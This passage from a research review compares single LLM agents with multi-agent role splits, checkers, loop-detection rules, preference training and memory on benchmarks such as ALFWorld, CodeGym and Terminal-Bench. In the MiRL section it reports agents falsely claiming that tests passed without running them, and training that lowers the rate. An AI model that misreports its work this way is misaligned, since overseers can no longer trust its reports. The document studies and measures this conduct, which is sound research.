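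This drop is consistent with the proof, which assumes that both arrangements give the model the same text. AFlow's separate calls received only what the workflow passed to them, while each role in the single conversation also received everything the earlier roles had written. The extra text seems to have hurt performance on HotpotQA, but it may have helped Qwen3-8B, whose HumanEval score rose from 86.8% to 90.5% when the roles shared a conversation.

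One shared conversation can't reproduce an isolated checker, because it can't hide the actor's history from the check. A program could open a new conversation for the check, but that would already be an isolated call. The result is therefore evidence against using separate agents that would all read the same history anyway. It doesn't show whether hiding the actor's history makes a check more accurate.

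### What gets lost in a message

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a general reason to expect that splitting loses something. Let $Y$ be the right answer, $C$ everything that a single agent has in its context, and $M$ the messages that a team's calls pass along. If the messages are produced from $C$ and nothing else, then

$$I(Y; C) \ge I(Y; M),$$

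where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. The reason is intuitive. Anyone who has the full context could write the same messages and then answer from them, so having the context can't be worse than having only the messages.

The inequality applies to a model that makes the best possible use of its context. A real model uses only part of the context, $\tilde C$, which may reveal less about the answer than $M$ does. Tran and Kiela therefore predict that a team can outperform a single agent that uses its context badly enough. The inequality also doesn't cover a checker that looks something up, because its message then contains information that wasn't in $C$.

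The tests used questions that need several facts, such as four-step questions from the MuSiQue collection. All systems had the same limit on thinking tokens. In the sequential team, a planner split the question into steps, a series of calls worked through them with equal shares of the thinking tokens, and a final call combined the results. The debate team had two debaters and a final call. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over four models and two sets of questions.

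| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential team | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 37.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 38.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 38.8 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 40.3 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 42.0 |

The teams beat the single agent only at the 100-token limit, which is too low for useful reasoning. The limit doesn't cover prompts or final answers, and a team writes several answers, so this extra text may explain their advantage there. From 500 tokens up, the single agent was ahead on average, although debate had almost caught up by 10,000. Results also varied by model. On MuSiQue, the single agent led the sequential team by about nine points with a DeepSeek model at 1,000 tokens, but with Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate often scored higher than the single agent.

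The systems didn't have to use all the tokens they were allowed. With a limit of 1,000, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote roughly 260 visible thinking tokens as a single agent and more than 500 in the sequential team. The single agent did better despite writing about half as many.

Tran and Kiela also compared the reasoning that the two systems wrote before answering. In 124 cases, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right as a single agent and wrong as a sequential team, and in 72 cases the reverse was true. The team's reasoning covered about twice as many people, places and other named things, which sometimes turned up an answer that the single agent had missed. But in 23 of the 124 cases where only the single agent was right, the team's reasoning contained the right answer and its final reply did not, a kind of loss that each handoff gives another chance to occur.

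### When the single agent's context is damaged

Tran and Kiela tested their predicted exception by damaging the text they gave Qwen3-30B in four ways. The single agent was still ahead of the sequential team when they masked 30% of the tokens or replaced them with random words. At 70%, the team was ahead, by a wider margin with replacement than with masking. The single agent kept a small lead when they deleted tokens, even at the heaviest level, and it also stayed ahead when they added irrelevant sentences on a similar topic.

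Splitting can therefore overtake a single agent, but in these tests it did so only when the input was severely damaged. The type of damage also matters for household agents, because a history full of failed commands and false thoughts is coherent but misleading, while random replacement words are mostly nonsense. Added distractors are perhaps closer to the clutter in a long agent history, and the single agent kept its lead with those. None of the four tests used a model's own earlier errors, which an isolated call is supposed to escape. Tran and Kiela also used only text questions, without tools or an environment.

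### Results from interactive tasks

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks in which agents had to act and read the results. The experiments used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with the same tools and task prompts throughout. In the first kind of team, agents worked independently and a program joined their outputs. In the second, a coordinator assigned and checked the work. In the third, agents debated as equals. The fourth combined a coordinator with direct messages between agents.

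| Benchmark | Single agent | Team with a coordinator | Best of the four teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (company research) | 35% | 63% | 63% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 32% | 32% | 35% |
| Terminal-Bench (command line) | 34% | 28% | 35% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52% | 51% | 51% |
| PlanCraft (crafting in Minecraft) | 57% | 28% | 35% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 63% | 62% | 66% |

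Picking the best of four teams for each row slightly overstates how well teams perform. Even so, only company research shows a large gain. In that task, one agent could read regulatory news while another went through filings and a third looked at operations, and the coordinator combined their findings. A single agent had to do all this in sequence and covered less.

In PlanCraft, each step depends on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the stone into place and crafts the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, though the recipe takes one lookup and every agent can see the inventory. The agents' messages about these tasks used up budget they needed for crafting.

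Household tasks are more like PlanCraft in this respect, because an agent has to find the egg before it can heat it, and heat it before it can put it on the table. Several rooms could be searched in parallel, but ALFWorld has only one body to search with. However, Kim and colleagues divided up the task itself, while a checker that reads one observation leaves the whole task with the actor and exchanges few messages.

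The study tried to match resources at an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt for every system. But the team with a coordinator took 27.7 turns on average, while the single agent took 7.2. The single agent also had about three times as many successes per thousand tokens as the team. Since their success rates were nearly equal, the team must have used about three times as many tokens in total. The matched count apparently left out some tokens, probably those in the messages, and this would have favored the teams.

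Checking did catch some errors. Kim and colleagues found that teams in which agents or a coordinator checked the work made about 23% fewer factual errors than the single agent, while independent agents made slightly more. In their abstract and introduction, they also emphasize error "amplification", which was 17.2 times the single agent's level for independent agents and 4.4 times for teams with a coordinator. Those figures estimate the extra work that errors cause, based on token counts. The share of failed tasks rose only by a factor of 1.1 to 1.3.

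### Do stronger models gain less from a team?

Kim and colleagues conclude that adding agents stops helping once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks. The journal version is titled *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), and that idea fits the break-even formula for checkers.

The 45% threshold is less certain than the general idea. The statistical model includes a term for how the benefit of more agents shrinks as the single agent's score rises. That term is significant in the basic analysis, but not after correcting for all the results coming from only six benchmarks. The effect of the single agent's score by itself remains significant after the correction. It is positive, so it mainly shows that benchmarks on which one agent does well are also easier for teams.

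The benchmark results also only partly fit the 45% threshold. Teams barely helped on Terminal-Bench, where the single agent scored below 45%, yet one kind of team gained three points on Workbench, where the single agent scored well above it. PlanCraft and company research differ both in their single-agent scores and in how easily the work divides, so either difference could explain their contrasting results.

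Mixing models didn't help. On BrowseComp-Plus, coordinator-led teams that combined stronger and weaker models scored an average of 12.6 points below teams made up only of the stronger model. In *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, a workflow that mixed GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 85.5 on DROP, while the best Haiku-only workflow scored 87.5.

### Failures that a role split can introduce

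Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, used more than 1,600 transcripts to sort the failures of seven multi-agent systems into 14 types, a scheme known as MAST. Repeating a completed step accounted for 15.7% of the labeled failures. Missing or incomplete checks accounted for 8.2%, and checks that passed something wrong for another 9.1%. Many of the systems had a checking role, but its checks were often superficial. Adding a check against the overall goal raised one system's success rate by 15.6%.

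These counts show that adding roles doesn't reliably stop repetition. They don't show that splitting caused the failures, because single agents repeat steps too and the study has no single-agent comparison. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) argues that step repetition doesn't arise when each agent has its own context. That seems too strong, given that Gumaan's agent repeated failed calls more often after the program had deleted them from its history.

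Repetition may also be the wrong thing to worry about. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the MAST labels to agents that investigate technical problems and compared failed runs with successful ones.

| Label | Model | Failed runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step repetition | Gemini 3 Flash | 71% | 59% |
| Incorrect verification | Gemini 3 Flash | 66% | 14% |
| Incorrect verification | Kimi K2 | 83% | 43% |
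| Incorrect verification | GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |

Most successful runs also contained repeated steps, while wrong verdicts were much more common in failed runs. Part of that difference comes from how wrong verdicts are labeled, since an agent that submits a wrong answer has usually approved it first. But a checker that approves errors is a more serious problem than an agent that repeats a step.

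Roles also have to exchange text in a form that the program can read. *MASLab* (2025) examined the failures of one multi-agent system, AgentVerse, running on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. On two of three benchmarks, more than half of the failures were formatting errors in which the system never produced an answer. In one step, for example, the model has to list a set number of agents in a fixed format, which a single agent answering the question directly doesn't need to do.

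A checker can create an endless loop. For *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a tool that searches an agent's source code for cycles of model or tool calls with no effective limit. They confirmed 68 such cycles in 47 of the 6,549 public projects they searched. Seventeen were retries without a limit, and 14 were conversations between agents with no limit on turns.

In one project, a planner prompts the model for a plan and tries to parse the reply. If parsing fails or the plan is rejected, the program prompts the model again, with no limit on the number of tries. A false alarm normally leads to one unnecessary revision, but here a check that keeps rejecting a good plan keeps the program running until someone stops it. This can easily happen if the planner's weights strongly favor one plan and the new prompt contains nothing that would change it. In a second project,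 when the model returns an empty reply, the program adds the line "Respond with a real output" to the history and calls the model again, so each failure also makes the context longer.

Fewer than 1% of the projects had a confirmed problem, but Hou and colleagues looked only for missing limits visible in the code. Their count leaves out agents that repeat steps without progress until they reach a limit. A cap on retries easily ends the cycles they found, but the program must still handle a plan that has failed its last check.

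### Where separation can still pay

Researchers who report gains from role splits can object that matching the budget doesn't make the comparison fair if the single agent can't use the extra tokens well. McClendon and colleagues' agent had a short context window, which more tokens in the same conversation would only have filled sooner, and Singh and colleagues' robot-arm agent already forgot its goal in long tasks. Both cases resemble Tran and Kiela's exception. Neither study gave the single agent as many calls as the team, so we don't know how much of the gain would remain in a matched comparison.

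Separation can also help if the information is already divided, for example because the documents are too long for one context or different agents have access to different records. But the agents then have to tell each other what they know. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with a puzzle that had four possible answers. Five agents all saw four clues that pointed to a wrong answer, and each also saw two of the six clues that pointed to the right one. Llama 3.1 8B got 18% right when the agents debated, compared with 1% for a vote without discussion that used about the same number of tokens.

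The agents got 18% of the puzzles right, which is below the 25% expected from guessing. They mostly failed to share their private clues, and every agent mentioned all of its own in only 6% of the puzzles. A single call that saw all the clues got 92.5% right with about one thirtieth of the tokens. The test used one small model and an artificial puzzle, but it shows how much accuracy can be lost by dividing information that would fit in one prompt.

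An outside test, such as a compiler, can also make a separate checker worthwhile, provided the single agent in the comparison gets the same test.

In ALFWorld, the actor receives every observation, and the text of an episode is short by current standards. An isolated checker could therefore help only when the actor misuses text it already has, as in the pot-and-pan episode. It may be possible to prevent that misuse with less compute than a separate call uses.

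## Other ways to stop a repeated error

Ordinary code, a different model or further training can help with an agent's errors without role prompts. Each remedy addresses particular causes, so one that stops a loop may not help when the agent misreads an object.

| Remedy | Cause it addresses | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Block or replace an exact repeat | Copying from the history, or a strong preference in the weights | Almost none |
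| Call a stronger model when a loop starts | A wrong preference in the weights | A few calls to that model |
| Train the agent | The weights, including how they respond to the history | A training run and access to the weights |
| Restate an old observation | A missing or unused fact | A lookup, or one call per option |
| Keep lessons from earlier tasks | A missing fact about how the environment works | Earlier attempts, and sometimes a call to write the lesson |
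| Check the action against the environment | A missing fact about what is possible now | Written rules or a simulator |

### Rules that detect an exact repeat

The simplest remedy is a few lines of code that compare each action and its reply with earlier ones. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes such a rule in OpenHands, an open-source platform for coding agents. The rule flags an agent as stuck when the same action has brought the same reply four times in a row. By then the agent has wasted several steps, and the rule can't detect a mistaken belief that leads to a different command each time.

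Chen and colleagues compared several ways for the program to respond once it has found a loop. They tested the small model Qwen3-8B in CodeGym, where an agent solves coding problems by calling functions one at a time. The program summarized older steps whenever the history passed 4,096 tokens. Each agent attempted the same 300 tasks.

| Response to a repeat | Tasks with a loop | Success | Steps per task | Tokens per task |
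|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 25.1% | 15.0 | 23,900 |
| Refuse the call and return the earlier result | 46.7% (attempted) | 25.3% | 14.7 | 24,900 |
| Remind the model that it is stuck | 58.7% | 23.7% | 14.9 | 23,200 |
| Have the model criticize its own work | 55.3% | 24.3% | 14.6 | 24,100 |
| End the episode | 57.3% | 21.7% | 13.1 | 21,600 |

These loop rates are much higher than those in *TIDE* because Chen and colleagues count any call that repeats an earlier one and gets the same reply, even if other steps came in between.

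None of the responses noticeably raised success. When the program refused repeated calls, the agent still proposed one in 71% of tasks, compared with 70% without the rule. The agent had to write out each refused call in full, so the rule didn't save any tokens.

Self-criticism is the closest of these to a role prompt, because it uses the same model for a different task. With it, the agent solved about two fewer tasks than with no help, a difference well within chance. Chen and colleagues didn't test a critic in an isolated call, so this is evidence against asking a stuck model to criticize itself, but not against every kind of checker.

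A fixed rule did much better in ALFWorld. Yu and colleagues tested it with Jev, a fast model that scores the valid commands and picks one without writing reasoning. Without the rule, Jev solved 104 of the 134 unseen tasks. All 30 failures were among the 44 tasks in which it repeated steps. When Jev proposed an action it had already taken twice in the same observed state, the rule replaced it with the highest-scoring action it had not yet tried twice. This raised the number of solved tasks to 119 without extra model calls.

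The difference probably comes from how the next action is chosen after the program blocks a repeat. In ALFWorld, the agent uses the next-best valid command, which often takes it somewhere new. In CodeGym, the program returned an old result and left the choice to the model that had just made the mistake.

An agent that rarely repeats itself can still fail its task. In MapReader, a game about finding and delivering an object, the rule cut Jev's excess repeats from 5,462 to 42, but Jev then solved only 62 of 100 tasks, up from 39.

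### Calling a stronger model when a loop starts

Yu and colleagues' own method, LoopRoute, uses the same trigger but hands control to a large language model. The large model reads the task, the history and a table of confirmed facts, takes up to two actions, and returns control to Jev. If Jev gets stuck again, LoopRoute repeats the handover.

| Agent in ALFWorld | Success | Seconds of model time per task | Cost per task |
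|---|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | 77.6% | 13 | $0.007 |
| Jev with the next-best rule | 88.8% | 13 | $0.006 |
| Jev, with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash for loops | 94.8% | 24 | $0.007 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash alone | 94.0% | 157 | $0.024 |
| Jev, with GPT-6 Astra for loops | 100% | 19 | $0.053 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | 100% | 65 | $0.460 |

The combined agents matched the large models and cost much less, but they took more actions. The combined agent with GPT-6 Astra took 27 actions per task, almost three times as many as GPT-6 Astra alone.

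To test whether the timing of the help mattered, Yu and colleagues also let the large model GLM-5.3 take single actions at random moments. In MapReader, the agent solved 74% of the tasks with random help and 99% with help triggered by a loop, although the large model took about the same number of actions in both cases. In ALFWorld, the agent solved 98% with random help and 99% with loop-triggered help, and it received slightly more help in the random condition. Occasional actions by a better model seem to be enough in ALFWorld, regardless of timing.

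LoopRoute addresses a wrong preference in a model's weights by bringing in a different model. Yu and colleagues did not compare it with a role split in which either Jev or the large model played both parts. As with InterAct, the gain therefore can't be attributed to dividing the work.

Loop detection also comes too late when a single mistake can ruin the task. In a cooking game, GPT-6 Astra solved all 100 tasks alone but only 83 with Jev. All 17 failures came after Jev had done something irreversible. A checker that examines each action before it is taken could in principle prevent such mistakes, which gives it an advantage over loop detection in these cases.

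### Training on the agent's own recoveries

Since blocking repeats didn't change what Qwen3-8B proposed, Chen and colleagues changed the model itself. Their method, DeLoop, collects training examples from episodes in which the agent escaped a loop. In one episode, the agent had to count groups of online servers on a grid. It repeated a search that kept returning the same server, and only later marked that server as visited. DeLoop used the repeated search as the rejected action $y^-$ and marking the server as the preferred action $y^+$, and paired both with the context $x$ from just before the repeat.

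The training method, direct preference optimization, minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the preference. The loss falls as the preferred action becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. Finding the pairs takes only a comparison of actions and replies, so nobody has to label them, and 83% of the 8,000 pairs came from episodes that failed.

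| Model in CodeGym, with summarized history | Tasks with a loop, before | After | Success, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.3% | 6.1% | 25.1% | 25.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.9% | 12.3% | 45.1% | 52.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.5% | 12.9% | 37.7% | 44.8% |

After training, the smallest model almost stopped looping but solved hardly any more tasks, because it had mainly learned to stop sooner. When Chen and colleagues restarted the agent from just before each of 250 recorded loops, the untrained model ended the task in 4% of cases and the trained one in 24%. Training also shortened the average episode from 15.0 steps to 4.7. On the 164 tasks that the trained model finished fastest, both models had a success rate of 30.1%, but the trained one took 2.7 steps instead of 13, so the loops had wasted computation on these tasks but had not caused the failures.

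After training, the two larger models solved more tasks, but most of the gain only offset the loss from summarizing their history. With its full history, the untrained 14B model solved 54.0%, slightly more than the trained model with summaries. An agent with room for its whole history may therefore gain less from training. Training still improved the 32B model when it had its full history, from 46.3% to 51.3%.

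DeLoop seems to act on more than one cause of repeated calls. When Chen and colleagues deleted the record of the latest call from a saved history, the untrained 8B model repeated that call 49% of the time, compared with 3% when the record was kept. A missing record alone can therefore cause a repeat. But in a quarter of its episodes, the untrained model repeated a call that was still in the context word for word. Training reduced both kinds of repeat.

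In ALFWorld, a version of the 8B model with extra training pairs from other environments looped in 28% of tasks instead of 55%, but solved only one more task (51 instead of 50). The 32B model, trained only on CodeGym, solved 57 tasks instead of 45. These are weak agents by current standards. Self-criticism is the only role-like baseline in the study, and DeLoop clearly reduced loops more than it did.

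### Training against named mistakes

DeLoop's training pairs come only from exact repeats. In *MiRL*, Tian, Khan and colleagues (2026) target broader habits, such as retrying without fixing the cause or claiming that tests passed without running them. They ran Qwen3.5-4B on 2,017 command-line tasks and had a larger model flag each wrong step. Claude Opus 5 then sorted the flagged steps into types. Eight types accounted for 52% of the 12,746 wrong steps.

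Training then started from saved histories that ended just before one of these mistakes. The agent earned a reward only if it passed the task's tests and a judge model found that it had avoided the mistake. On new histories, the trained agent repeated the measured mistakes 43% to 57% less often on average, depending on the judge. False claims about tests fell from 27% to 8% by one judge's count and from 30% to 12% by the other's.

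Rewarding success alone was less reliable. Tian and colleagues compared their agent with TMax-4B, the same base model rewarded only for passing the tests. TMax-4B made false claims nearly as often as the base model. One judge found that it retried without fixing the cause less often than the base model, but the other found that it did so more often, 35% of the time instead of 30%.

MiRL scored 51.8% on Terminal-Bench Lite, a set of command-line tasks, and TMax-4B scored 47.4%. On the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1, they scored about the same. Adding the judge's verdict to the reward raised the Terminal-Bench Lite score by 6.5 points. The whole procedure cost about $1,960, a little over half as much as TMax-4B.

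MiRL uses several models in checking roles, but only during training. Afterward, the agent runs alone, which saves the compute of running a checker at each step. Tian and colleagues trained one small model and didn't compare it with an agent that has a checker while it works, so we don't know which would make fewer mistakes.

### Imagined outcomes and recalled facts

Chen and Chen's study of self-simulation tests most directly whether a second call to the same model adds anything. At each step in ALFWorld, the agent sampled eight possible actions and kept up to four different ones. The same model then wrote a note imagining the result of each action, read the action and note together, and rated the action. Chen and Chen varied only the notes.

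| Note on each proposed action | Qwen3.8-27B, success | Qwen3.8-27B, moves back to a searched place | Gemma-4-31B, success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No proposals or ratings, just the first choice | 74.6% | 51% | 77.6% |
| No note | 81.3% | 39% | 70.9% |
| What the action is for | 86.6% | 31% | 73.9% |
| What the agent last saw there | 87.3% | 29% | 72.4% |
| Imagined result | 90.3% | 32% | 76.9% |
| Imagined result, attached to the wrong action | 76.1% | 40% | not tested |
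| True result | 88.8% | 35% | 77.6% |

Imagined results helped Qwen as much as true ones did, although most of them were wrong. When the agent went to a new place because it had imagined the target there, it found the target about a third of the time. This was about twice the rate for first visits without notes, which was 16%. The imagined results therefore included some sensible guesses about where objects tend to be.

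Another part of the gain came from memory. A note that only repeated what the agent had last seen at a place, or stated that it had not been there, produced 6 of the 9 points. The note made the agent less likely to search the same shelves twice. The remaining 3 points amount to four games out of 134, which could be chance. Looking up an old observation takes very little computation, while imagining results takes an extra model call for every proposal at every step.

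The results for Gemma are less encouraging. Rating actions without notes lowered its score. Adding imagined results raised the score by 6 points, but Gemma still solved one game fewer than when it took its first choice, despite the extra calls. The recalled observations added only 1.5 points, or two games. The two-thirds figure is therefore a result for one model and not a general rule, and Chen and Chen ran each version only once.

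### What this implies for a checker

Chen and Chen also tested 1,590 single decisions, for which a planning program supplied the best action. True results raised the accuracy of three models by 8 to 11 points, while imagined results changed it by about a point at most. Recalled observations didn't help either, so restating a fact helped only over whole episodes, where the model otherwise has to find it in a long history.

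One version resembled a same-model checker. Before predicting an action's result, the model had to state whether the action was possible, for example whether the agent was holding the object it was about to put down.

| Model | Impossible actions imagined as successful, before the check | After | Change in accuracy from checked notes | From notes corrected by the environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
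| Llama-3.1-8B | 86% | 32% | −0.4 | +5.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 25% | 11% | +1.3 | +2.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 27% | 3% | −0.2 | +2.3 |

The check caught many more impossible actions but didn't improve the choices much. Llama also began to reject a quarter of the possible actions. The two larger models mostly recognized impossible actions that they would have avoided anyway. When Llama read notes written by the stronger Qwen model, its accuracy rose by 5 points, almost as much as when the environment corrected Llama's own notes.

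A checker that restates what the actor already knows is therefore most likely to help with a fact from many steps ago, such as the second pillow on the armchair. It should help less in the pot-and-pan case, where the word "pot" is in the latest observation. Even for old facts, the checker should be compared with a program that looks up the last observation, and it is worth using only if it does better. The restated fact also has to appear next to the right option. When Chen and Chen attached the imagined results to the wrong actions, Qwen did worse than with no notes.

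### Lessons from earlier tasks

An agent can also keep a record of earlier tasks, but the record may preserve its errors. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) compared agents that stored past episodes with agents that stored rules and summaries written from them. Another design stored only the episodes. When past results suggested that advice would help with the current task, a model wrote some, and the program deleted it afterward. The agents practiced for ten rounds of 50 tasks before the final test on ALFWorld's 134 unseen tasks.

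| What the agent kept | Llama-4-Scout | Qwen3-Coder-Next | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 29.3% | 70.4% | 72.7% |
| Past episodes | 41.6% | 84.4% | 96.0% |
| Rules and summaries | 42.7% | 84.7% | 92.7% |
| Both | 33.3% | 81.9% | 95.3% |
| Past episodes, plus temporary advice | 54.7% | 96.0% | 97.3% |

Despite the paper's title, all four of these designs did better in ALFWorld than an agent with no memory. But some other forms of memory hurt performance. ExpeL, an older method that also learns from stored experience, scored only 7.2% with Llama but did well with the other two models. Storing the temporary advice instead of deleting it lowered Qwen's success from 96.0% to 92.7% and Llama's from 54.7% to 26.7%, which is slightly below Llama's score with no memory.

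Wang and colleagues suggest that an error can survive after the program deletes a bad rule. While the rule is in use, it shapes the agent's actions, and the program stores the episode. When the model later summarizes that episode, it may write the same bad rule again. The evidence for this is only a correlation. Rules written from episodes that had used a suspect rule were more often suspect themselves. The team called a rule suspect if tasks that used it had a lower success rate, so a group of hard tasks could produce the same correlation.

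Temporary advice resembles a role split, since one call produces advice that other calls use. It beat reading the raw episodes by about 12 points with two of the models and 1 point with the third. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the role, because the program also chose different episodes depending on the kind of advice. Using advice didn't greatly increase the total number of calls per ALFWorld task, which fell from 17.9 to 15.1 with Llama and rose from 10.9 to 11.8 with Qwen.

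### Checks by the environment

An environment can supply a fact that the model doesn't have, as ALFWorld's list of valid commands does before each action.

Peng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry*, built such a check for a puzzle in which two agents sort objects into bins. Each agent has only some of the rules for where objects belong. At every turn, the model writes four possible actions, and a program takes the first one that passes its checks. The program rejects moves that are physically impossible, messages that repeat known information, and placements that contradict the rules the agent has.

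| Model | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51% | 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27% | 47% |

These gains are large, and the program needs no training or second model. But besides passing on the environment's reply, the program combines known rules to derive new ones, which is part of solving the puzzle. The agent with the check also gets four attempts per turn. Peng and colleagues compared this agent with the same model without the check. That comparison shows the combined effect of these features, but not how a language-model checker would have done in the program's place.

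Chen and Chen's environment corrections come closer to that comparison. They compared feedback from the game with the model's own judgment of the same actions, and the game's feedback helped more. To get that feedback, they replayed each game and tried every proposed action. An agent outside a simulator usually can't try an action and take it back, so it has to rely on conditions that a program can test beforehand, such as whether a file exists or a command is valid.
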